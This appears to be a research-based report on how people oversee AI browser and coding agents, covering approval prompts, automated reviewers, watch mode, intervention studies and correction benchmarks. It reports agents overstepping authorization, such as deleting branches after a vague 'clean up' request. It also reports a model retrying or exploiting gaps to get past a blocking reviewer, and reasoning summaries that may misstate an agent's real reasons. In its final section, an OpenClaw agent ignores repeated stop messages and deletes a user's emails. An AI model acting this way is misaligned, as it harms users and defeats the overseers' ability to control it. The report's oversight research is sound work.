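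The 93% approval rate does not prove this on its own. Most of the commands were probably fine, and users still refused about one in 14. A better measure would be how often people approve a harmful action, which Anthropic does not report. Still, someone who has to answer about 14 questions for each one worth refusing will very likely get careless.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, partly because programmers can check those edits through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first flagged.

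Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting remote copies of code after a vague request to "clean up old branches". The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

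In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. A browser agent could similarly take approval of one purchase as approval of the next.

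Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It is unknown how auto mode compares with a tired person clicking "approve". The 52 test cases cannot show this, because some came from sessions in which an employee had caught and refused the action.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This avoids many interruptions, but it gives the agent a chance to work around a refusal. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, and OpenAI tested how its models respond to being blocked by it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something very similar.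 In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in Auto-review, which had been deliberately misconfigured for the test. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts, although OpenAI cautions that this does not show it would respect every restriction elsewhere.

All of these error rates come from coding or office work rather than from browser agents, and review is probably harder on the web. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files or web pages the agent has read, which protects it from malicious text in them. A command such as "delete this branch" makes sense without that context. But a browser agent's action may be only a click at a certain position on the screen, and a reviewer would need to see the page to know what the click does, which would expose it to any malicious text there.

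Anthropic has brought the idea to the browser anyway, in the "Automatically approve" mode of Claude in Chrome. If Claude's actions keep getting blocked, it goes back to asking the user about each step. Anthropic says that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check before release, but its guide gives no error rates. OpenAI reviews each call to a site tool, a function that a website offers to agents so they don't have to rely on clicking. OpenAI says that ChatGPT examines both the tool and the information it would receive. These calls should be easier to judge than clicks because they include a named function and its data, but only some websites offer site tools.

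### What a gate at the checkout can still catch

When the agent asks for confirmation at checkout, the shopper may still be able to catch an earlier mistake. If the agent has put smoked salmon in the basket and the shopper wanted fresh, the shopper can read the list of items and refuse. If the product accepts more than a yes or no, the shopper can also steer the agent at this point. OpenAI said in 2025 that users could correct mistakes or redirect ChatGPT agent when it asked for confirmation.

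This works only for mistakes that are visible at the end. If the agent rejected the best shop because it misread the delivery area, or filtered out the cheaper brands in its third step, the basket still looks reasonable and the shopper has no reason to refuse. A late correction can also mean repeating most of the run, for example if the agent chose the wrong delivery date first and then picked only items available on that date. A shopper in a hurry may well accept the wrong date instead.

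The shopper also relies on the agent's account of what it is about to do. Before sharing sensitive information, ChatGPT explains what it will share, where it will send it and why. This explanation is useful when the agent has understood the situation, but if it has mistaken a copycat site for the real shop, the explanation will repeat the mistake just as confidently.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its reviewer sees, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages along with the outputs of the agent's tools, the reviewer did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more room to influence the decision. A person asked to approve an action often has to rely mainly on the agent's explanation, which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer.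 Anthropic's test does not show whether people resist that influence better or worse than a model does.

If the product shows the live page, the shopper can read the basket there before agreeing instead of relying on the explanation. This takes longer than clicking "approve" and requires the shopper to be present. On sensitive sites, watch mode was meant to ensure that presence by pausing ChatGPT agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation.

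## Whether people can supervise an agent while it works

Pausing the agent when the user leaves solves only the first part of the problem. To keep smoked salmon out of the basket, a shopper has to be watching, understand what the agent is about to do, realise that it is wrong and stop it before it clicks. Suppose the shopper manages each step nine times out of ten when the earlier steps have succeeded. They would prevent only about two-thirds of such mistakes ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$).

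Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew up a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they found that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and intervene in time. The first requirement matters because a shopper who does not know that agents struggle with drop-down menus, for example, has no reason to look more closely when one appears.

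### What watch mode can detect

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator and kept it for ChatGPT agent. As OpenAI described it in July 2025, watch mode switched on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. It stayed on for the rest of the run and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left. OpenAI hoped this would limit the damage from prompt injection (text on a page that the agent mistakes for an instruction), the agent's own mistakes, and users' harmful requests.

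OpenAI did not explain what counted as inactive. Software can detect mouse movements, typing and which window is in front, but not whether the user has read the word "smoked". Someone who looks at their phone and nudges the mouse now and then would probably count as active, and someone who reads the page carefully without touching anything might be counted as inactive.

There is some evidence that people type less when they are checking carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the mistake, against 43% when they missed it. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements did not reliably separate the two groups. Watching a browser is different from reviewing code, but a product that measures attention by counting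 inputs could easily give attentive users lower scores than inattentive ones.

It is unclear whether any current product still uses watch mode. OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the feature. ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, can keep running while the user is away, so OpenAI does not generally require the user to be present, though it may still do so on sensitive sites.

### Attention to a machine that usually works

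Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, knew about this problem decades before language models existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which a system that does most of the work leaves the operator to step in when it fails, but also takes away the practice and awareness they need to do so.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies earlier research on automation to AI agents. People who monitor a reliable system become complacent and check it less. They also tend to accept its suggestions even when these are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. People who no longer do the task themselves lose track of its current state, so they find it harder to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while also guarding against the agent's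 errors, and that approval fatigue makes it harder to guard against those errors.

Complacency is partly reasonable. If an agent fills 99 shopping baskets correctly, checking every item in the hundredth feels like a waste of time, and usually is. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several described reasoning this way, checking closely at first and less once the system had proved reliable. Some knew they were being careless, while others realised it only after a visible error, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

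Their experiment then tested how well people notice errors that nothing draws attention to. Each participant completed six programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). Of the confidence ratings they gave for solutions with a missed defect, 79% were 4 or 5 out of 5.

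A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that a single task without problems makes supervisors stop paying attention, but the result fits the older research well.

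Experienced professionals also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. A shopper might similarly assume that a basket is correct because it contains the right number of items.

### What the screen shows and omits

Browser agents give the user up to three kinds of information about a run. A live view shows the browser. An action trace lists what the agent has done, often with screenshots. A reasoning summary explains the agent's reasons.

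| Source | What it shows | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | The current page and each click | Reasons, earlier steps, other tabs |
| Action trace | The order of the steps, also after the run | What the agent failed to look at |
| Reasoning summary | The agent's stated reasons | Details of each step, and sometimes the real reasons |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested human supervision of Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that lets users edit its plan, watch it live and take over. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in five of ten, and comparing aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve.

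In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizers section, and a list of its actions does not show a step it skipped. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating a child's ticket price that it could not find. It did this six times, and only three of the participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, one of them because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

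In a second study, 12 people judged an agent's finished answers with the help of different summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when given a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. Even with the checklist, they misjudged 35% of the wrong answers. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked sensible.

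The third study, with 12 new participants, put the checklist into a full interface and compared that interface with the existing one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that rows of green check marks contributed to this. Even with the new interface, participants who spotted an error took nearly four minutes to do so. They had time because they were reviewing finished runs, but a shopper trying to correct an agent as it works would not, since the agent takes a step every 13 seconds.

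Reasoning summaries may also misrepresent why an agent acted, as in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, based on interviews with software practitioners, that even an accurate explanation helps only if the user can keep up with it. One participant complained that following the agent too closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

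*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, notes that users who distrust an agent's report have to inspect the trace themselves. Some researchers therefore want software to do part of the reading. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to its user, and the evidence for those choices. Such a monitor would have to find choices like the assumption about Washington state.

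### Supervision on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closest to testing watch mode. They built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the video, let it play to show they approved of what Operator was doing, or skip ahead to show they objected, but they could not redirect a live agent.

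The researchers write that supervision reduced manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone had already avoided the pattern, and a decline in two. The simple average of the avoidance rates for the 16 patterns rises from 72% to 85%.

Not all of this gain came from supervision, because the comparison is with people who had no agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants who supervised the agent did worst on those five, avoiding them between 25% and 82% of the time. People working alone also found those five the hardest.

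People also noticed less when they supervised an agent. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted its choice of trash bags, but later revisited the page and thought the bags might be too small. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, for example by assuming it had chosen the cheapest item.

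In a larger experiment, 48 people tried four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*). The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the action once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve users' intervention as much. Whether people intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

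This result seems the most useful one for designers, because a takeover button helps little if the user doesn't realise that the next click matters.

### When people do step in

People intervene a lot when the software encourages them to. Guo and colleagues collected CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 runs with over 4,200 actions by people and agents. Their 20 participants, aged 20 to 30 and familiar with AI agents, each completed ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing. One standard task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Most of the tasks participants chose were searches for information.

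The agent ran in CowPilot, a Chrome extension that highlights each proposed action and lets the user pause the agent or take over at any time. The results therefore describe how people use an agent built for intervention. Users of a product without a takeover button could not behave this way.

Guo and colleagues report that human actions made up 21.63% of the steps in standard tasks and 16.06% in the participants' own tasks. These figures do not quite match the others they report. The average run had 1.6 human actions out of 8.7 on standard tasks (18%) and 0.9 out of 7.0 on participants' own tasks (13%), while the totals of 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions give a human share of 35%. People therefore performed between about 13% and 35% of the actions, depending on which figures are right.

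Two of the three main reasons participants intervened were agent errors and difficult pages. The agent clicked the wrong element, acted too early, or kept repeating a failed action until somebody stopped it. It also had trouble with drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs, and sometimes failed to load part of a page.

The third reason was preference. In some runs the agent ignored a stated requirement, such as a price limit of $100 for shoes. In others the user had not stated the preference in advance. Participants asked for toothpaste and thought of the brand only when they saw the agent choosing, so a more careful request would not have helped.

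Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and how late in the run they intervened, and by whether they then let the agent continue.

| Style | How often they intervened | When | Whether they handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | Seldom relevant |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Frequently | Fairly late | Sometimes |
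| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently |

The researchers chose to use four groups and studied only 20 people, so there may well be more or fewer styles. The differences still matter for products. A stop button is enough for hands-off users, and it is acceptable to takeover users if they can finish the task by hand. The other two groups need to be able to return control to the agent.

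### Predicting when the user would step in

If people struggle to recognise the right moment, perhaps the agent could do it for them. Guo and colleagues trained language models on CowCorpus to estimate, before each action, the probability that the user would intervene:

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the user intervenes at step $t$ and 0 if not. The model receives the current page $o_t$, the agent's proposed action $\hat{a}_t$ and the history of the run $\tau_{t-1}$. It then either prompts the user or lets the agent continue.

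The researchers report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the smaller LLaVA 8B rose from 18.3% to 81.7%.

The gain from training looks larger than it is because Gemma had previously predicted an intervention at nearly every step, while users intervened at only about 15% of the steps in the test. A program that never predicted an intervention would also have scored 85.3%.

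The share of interventions that a model catches is more informative. Users intervened at 37 of the test's 251 steps. By the published rates, the trained Gemma model predicted 8 of these interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training but with two examples and time to reason, caught 21 and raised 74 false alarms. An agent that relied on the trained Gemma model to decide when to ask would have carried on at 29 of the 37 steps where users stepped in.

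Guo and colleagues also put their smaller trained model into a working agent, which then asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original group. Their average rating across six questions, on topics such as effort, control and speed, was 36.8% higher than the original agent's. The underlying agent was the same, so the change in when it asked for help probably raised the ratings. However, most of the participants were new, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two versions. People may also just prefer fewer interruptions, so the ratings do not show that the new version let fewer mistakes through.

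### Whether practice makes better supervisors

The largest body of data on how supervision changes with experience comes from a coding agent, Claude Code, which Anthropic studied in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks the user something or is interrupted, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

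Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but there are more mundane explanations. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they turn off the approval prompts, the same correction counts as an interruption. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who found the product useful were presumably also more likely to reach 750 sessions.

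People interrupt an agent for several reasons, not only because they caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed the requirements in 5%. The study does not measure how many turns should have been interrupted but were not.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, suggests that skill at the task matters more than experience with agents. Participants who often used AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did. Skill in the programming language did help, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

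The Claude Code pattern probably does not carry over in full to browsers. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. But a browser agent's message reaches the recipient as soon as the agent sends it. Programmers also get far more practice supervising agents. Someone who has an agent order groceries once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions.

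A shopping agent's work is easier to check than a coding agent's, because anyone can tell whether a basket contains the right fish, while judging code takes training. Even so, the rise in auto-approval seems more likely to carry over to browser agents than the rise in interruptions. A browser user can switch off most prompts with a single setting, whereas interrupting well takes constant attention.

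## What happens when a user redirects or stops the agent

Suppose the shopper notices the smoked salmon in time, and the product has a text box for corrections. The software still has to deliver the message before checkout, and the model has to act on it. Either part can fail without the other. The agent may receive "fresh, not smoked" immediately, agree, and buy the smoked salmon anyway. Or the message may wait in a queue until after the purchase, in which case a better model would not help. Most research has tested only the model's part, by making sure the message arrives and then checking whether the agent does what the user now wants.

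### Three ways to change a request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests browser agents on three kinds of changed request. An addition supplies a detail the user left out, a revision corrects something the user got wrong, and a retraction withdraws a requirement the user no longer cares about.

| Change | First request | Message during the run |
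|---|---|---|
| Addition | Find the cheapest salmon | It has to be fresh |
| Revision | Find the cheapest smoked salmon | Sorry, I meant fresh |
| Retraction | Find the cheapest fresh organic salmon | It doesn't have to be organic |

In all three cases the shopper ends up wanting the cheapest fresh salmon. InterruptBench also keeps the user's final goal fixed. Zou and colleagues took 165 existing web tasks on a shopping site, a shop's management pages, a forum, a map and a site for programmers, and had Claude Opus 4.5 split each one into a first request and a later message that together meant the same as the original. This let them keep the original's automatic check for success. They also reviewed the messages by hand to confirm that the agent needed each one to get the right answer.

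The agent first carried out the incomplete or mistaken request by itself so that the researchers could see how many actions it took. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth.

They measured success within a limited number of further actions:

$$SR(k) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } \tau_i \le k}{N}$$

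Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to complete task $i$. $SR(10)$ is the share of tasks the agent completed within ten actions after the message.

### How much the message helped

In the addition tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, succeeded in between 23% and 30%. Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. Opus reached about 50% after ten actions, which would take about two minutes if each step took 13 seconds, the average for Guo and colleagues' agent.

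These rates include some tasks that the agent would have got right without the message. To find out how many, Zou and colleagues also scored runs in which the agent never received the message. The percentages below come from their counts of successful runs. Each arrow goes from the result without the message to the result with it. For Mistral's additions, the counts give 22%, not the 23% in their text.

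| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The salmon example shows why the starting points differ. A user who asks for smoked salmon and then switches to fresh will almost never get the right product by luck. But if the cheapest fresh salmon in the shop is organic, a user who asks for organic and then drops that requirement may well get the right product anyway. Opus had similar final scores on all three kinds of change, but the message raised its success rate by 52 percentage points for revisions and only 21 for retractions.

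No run gave the agent the complete request at the start, so the test has no upper limit to compare these results with. Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks even with the message, but some of those tasks may have been too hard for it anyway. The failure rate therefore doesn't mean that Opus ignores or misunderstands almost half of its corrections.

Zou and colleagues describe one failure that does come from mishandling the user's message. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point. The user then asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the routes. A user who read only the answer from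 the failed run could easily think the agent had used the new starting point.

### When a message does harm

Sometimes the agent would have succeeded without the message but failed after receiving it. Depending on the model, this happened in 1 to 5 of the 165 addition tasks, 0 to 2 of the revision tasks, and 5 to 10 of the retraction tasks.

Zou and colleagues call these cases relatively rare in the addition tests, but a message can only spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded, so the cases should be compared with the small number of such runs rather than with 165. Across all six models and all three kinds of change, 335 runs would have succeeded without the message, and 70 of them, about one in five, failed with it. The message also turned 763 failures into successes, about 11 times as many. For retractions the ratio was only about 4 to 1.

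Chance probably accounts for part of this, since agents often succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, the model Kimi K2.6 solved 27% of a set of interactive tasks in one attempt, but 39% in at least one of six attempts. Even without a message, some of the 70 spoiled runs might have failed on a second try, and some of the 763 rescued runs might have succeeded.

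The spoiled runs can also waste a lot of time. In Sonnet's four spoiled addition runs, the agent took about 22 more actions on average than it had without the message, and then failed. To a user watching, it would have seemed to be working hard on the correction.

### Several messages, and late ones

To test repeated interruptions, Zou and colleagues also split each task into a first request and three later messages, which mixed additions, revisions and retractions. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with none of the later messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. The request was incomplete or wrong until the agent had all three messages, so these results do not show that frequent interruptions make an agent better.

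The runs in which the agent eventually received the complete request give a more informative comparison. Opus scored 55% when the missing information came in one addition and 42% when it came in three mixed messages. Mistral fell from 22% to 14%, while Haiku stayed at about 39%. DeepSeek did slightly worse after the third message than after the second, even though the third completed the request. The rewritten tasks differed between the two tests, so these gaps only roughly measure how much extra changes lower performance.

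The effect of timing is less clear. Opus's success rate rose from 47% when the message came 20% of the way through a task to 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models get worse as the message comes later, because they have trouble correcting what they have already done. However, their published table contains a copying error. From the 40% point onwards, DeepSeek's results are identical to Haiku's on every website, so at least one model's figures must be wrong. The conclusion may still be true, but this table is weak evidence for it.

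InterruptBench is easier for the agent than a real shop would be. Every message arrives during the run, and the software always passes it to the model. By design, no message invalidates the agent's earlier progress, so the agent may have to correct a form field but never has to cancel an order or retract an email. The messages are also short and clear because a language model wrote them. *RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected instructions from real people using a web assistant and found that these can be ambiguous and shift as the user's thinking changes. Users normally type things like "No, the other one", which would be hard to use in a test with one right answer.

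### Newer models

The models in InterruptBench date from late 2025 or earlier. The closest newer test, *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), gave 181 web tasks to five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also added a conditional change, such as allowing overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more. For the shopper, this would be "if fresh costs much more than frozen, get frozen". The agent has to check the prices to determine which request applies.

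DynaRev sends each message when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as when it has seen the search results, rather than at 60% of the run. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because a message at 60% might reach one agent while it is still searching and another when it is nearly done. In 47% of the tasks examined, different agents reached the same stage at points more than 40 percentage points apart in their runs.

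The five models fully completed 28% to 43% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%, and satisfied 60% to 74% of the individual requirements. These rates do not show that agents have got worse since InterruptBench, because the tasks differ, some have around ten requirements, and missing one counts as failure. An agent that finishes before a change arrives also fails the requirements in that change, a problem that real users of a fast agent would have too.

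DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest rate of full success, but it also judged the results, so its lead is somewhat suspect. Three of the five models are "Flash" versions, which companies build to be fast and cheap, so the strongest current agents may do better.

After a user changed the request, the agents' next few actions fitted the new request in 67% to 69% of cases. These early actions only weakly predicted the final result. Claude Opus 5.5 eventually satisfied 68% of a change's requirements when its first reaction was right, and 63% when it was not. A shopper who sees the agent remove the smoked salmon from the basket therefore still has to check what it buys.

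DynaRev also makes a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. On 30 tasks with additions, it gave agents the same requirements either all at the start or in stages. Across the five models, results were better with staged requirements in 32% of cases, worse in 28% and the same in 40%. With staging, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on both sets of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol did better on both, though each set had only 15 tasks. Staged requests usually took more actions. So adding details midway does not seem to harm agents in general, although it may harm particular models.

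The most practical finding concerns what the software should do with a change once it arrives. Zhang and colleagues tried several methods with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| What happens when the user changes the request | Requirements satisfied | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Add the message to the conversation and continue | 65% | 50 |
| Rewrite everything as one updated request and continue | 72% | 45 |
| Clear the agent's history but keep the page open | 65% | 54 |
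| Reset the browser | 59% | 60 |
| Reset the browser and rewrite the request | 53% | 62 |

Keeping the page open saves the agent from repeating work, which is a reason to leave it open for a follow-up run, as products such as Browser Use do. Users could probably get some of the benefit of rewriting by sending a full request, such as "the cheapest fresh salmon for four, delivered on Saturday", instead of just "not smoked", but the study tested only rewriting by software, with one model.

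Rewriting probably helps because old instructions keep influencing the model after the user has withdrawn them. The similarly titled *When Users Change Their Minds*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), measured this effect in eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Its main tests used programming, mathematics, database and similar tasks rather than websites. The models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they got the final request in a single message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from a conversation full of replaced and withdrawn requirements.

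The user's changes lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a conversation of many turns without changes, and 0.47 for one of the same length with changes. The conversations contained far more changes than most shoppers would make, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict results for grocery orders.

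Summarising the conversation did not reliably help either. One summarising system scored 0.35 and another 0.39, against 0.37 with no summary. A summary may keep both "smoked" and "fresh" without making clear which still applies. It may also keep a decision based on the old request, such as choosing a shop for its smoked fish. When a separate model kept a list of the current requirements, the score rose to 0.47, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55. That is still well below 0.78, so the models made mistakes even with the correct list alongside the old conversation.

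The timing of a correction also matters. In *DeskCraft*, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 handled specific corrections to delivered work better than interruptions mid-task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are better at making a limited edit than at repairing a half-finished plan. If this holds for shopping, a user who sees the agent add the wrong salmon to the basket might do better to let it finish filling the basket and then ask for a swap, as long as it stops before paying.

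### Handing control back after a takeover

In a takeover, the user makes the change directly, so the agent has no instruction to misunderstand. But the agent has to work out what the user did before it can continue.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes the usual case, a login. The agent pauses, and the user takes over the remote browser, signs in and returns control. The system takes no screenshots while the user is in control, which protects passwords but leaves the agent with no visual record of what the user did. The agent then tries to continue from where it was. OpenAI warns that sometimes "takeover or resume cannot be completed", and the agent may then have to re-establish the run or ask the user again.

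OpenAI does not say how often this happens, or how much of the earlier work the agent keeps when it re-establishes a run. If the shopper had to start again, the new request would have counted towards their monthly limit, which was 40 on the Plus plan. Logins and clarifications during a run did not count.

A login is probably the easiest takeover to recover from, because the user has given the agent access to a page without changing the task. Recovery is harder if the user swaps the smoked salmon for another product and removes one of two packs of miso. The agent's history still lists smoked salmon and two packs of miso. When the agent checks the basket again, it can detect the difference, but it can't tell whether the user wanted the change or the website made an error. It might assume an error and put the smoked salmon back.

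Chromium returns to reflecting after a pause, which reduces this risk but does not tell the agent why the basket changed. A short note such as "I changed the salmon, leave it as it is" would explain the change, if the product accepts notes. Some participants in Guo and colleagues' study consistently handed control back to the agent, so resuming can work well enough for people to keep using it, at least in an agent built for takeovers.

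The benchmarks above test how agents handle messages from the user but don't cover the user taking control of the browser. There seems to be no published figure for how often a commercial browser agent resumes correctly after a takeover, which is surprising given how many tasks require a login.

### The stop messages that an OpenClaw agent ignored

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that an AI agent, OpenClaw, had started deleting the email in her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison's blog (2026) reproduces her statement and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

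Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". When she saw what it was doing, she asked it at 6:00 pm to explain. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on issuing commands, one of them under the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

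Yue said the agent lost her original instruction because her large inbox triggered compaction, a process in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Compaction happens when a conversation outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, presumably because the conversation never outgrew the window.

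This is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central reports that Yue had also tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. She thought she might have missed one but had not worked that part out. The account rests on her posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the case as something she reported.

The later messages most likely failed because OpenClaw's software recognised only certain exact phrases as stop commands and treated everything else as ordinary messages for the model. Losing the first instruction does not explain their failure. Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own, though Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her it would have worked.

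OpenClaw (2026) then expanded the list of phrases in version 2026.2.24, whose number corresponds to the date after Yue's post. The new phrases included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages she had sent. The release notes do not mention her, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. A phrase still had to be the entire message, so "stop, you're deleting the wrong emails" might not have been recognized.

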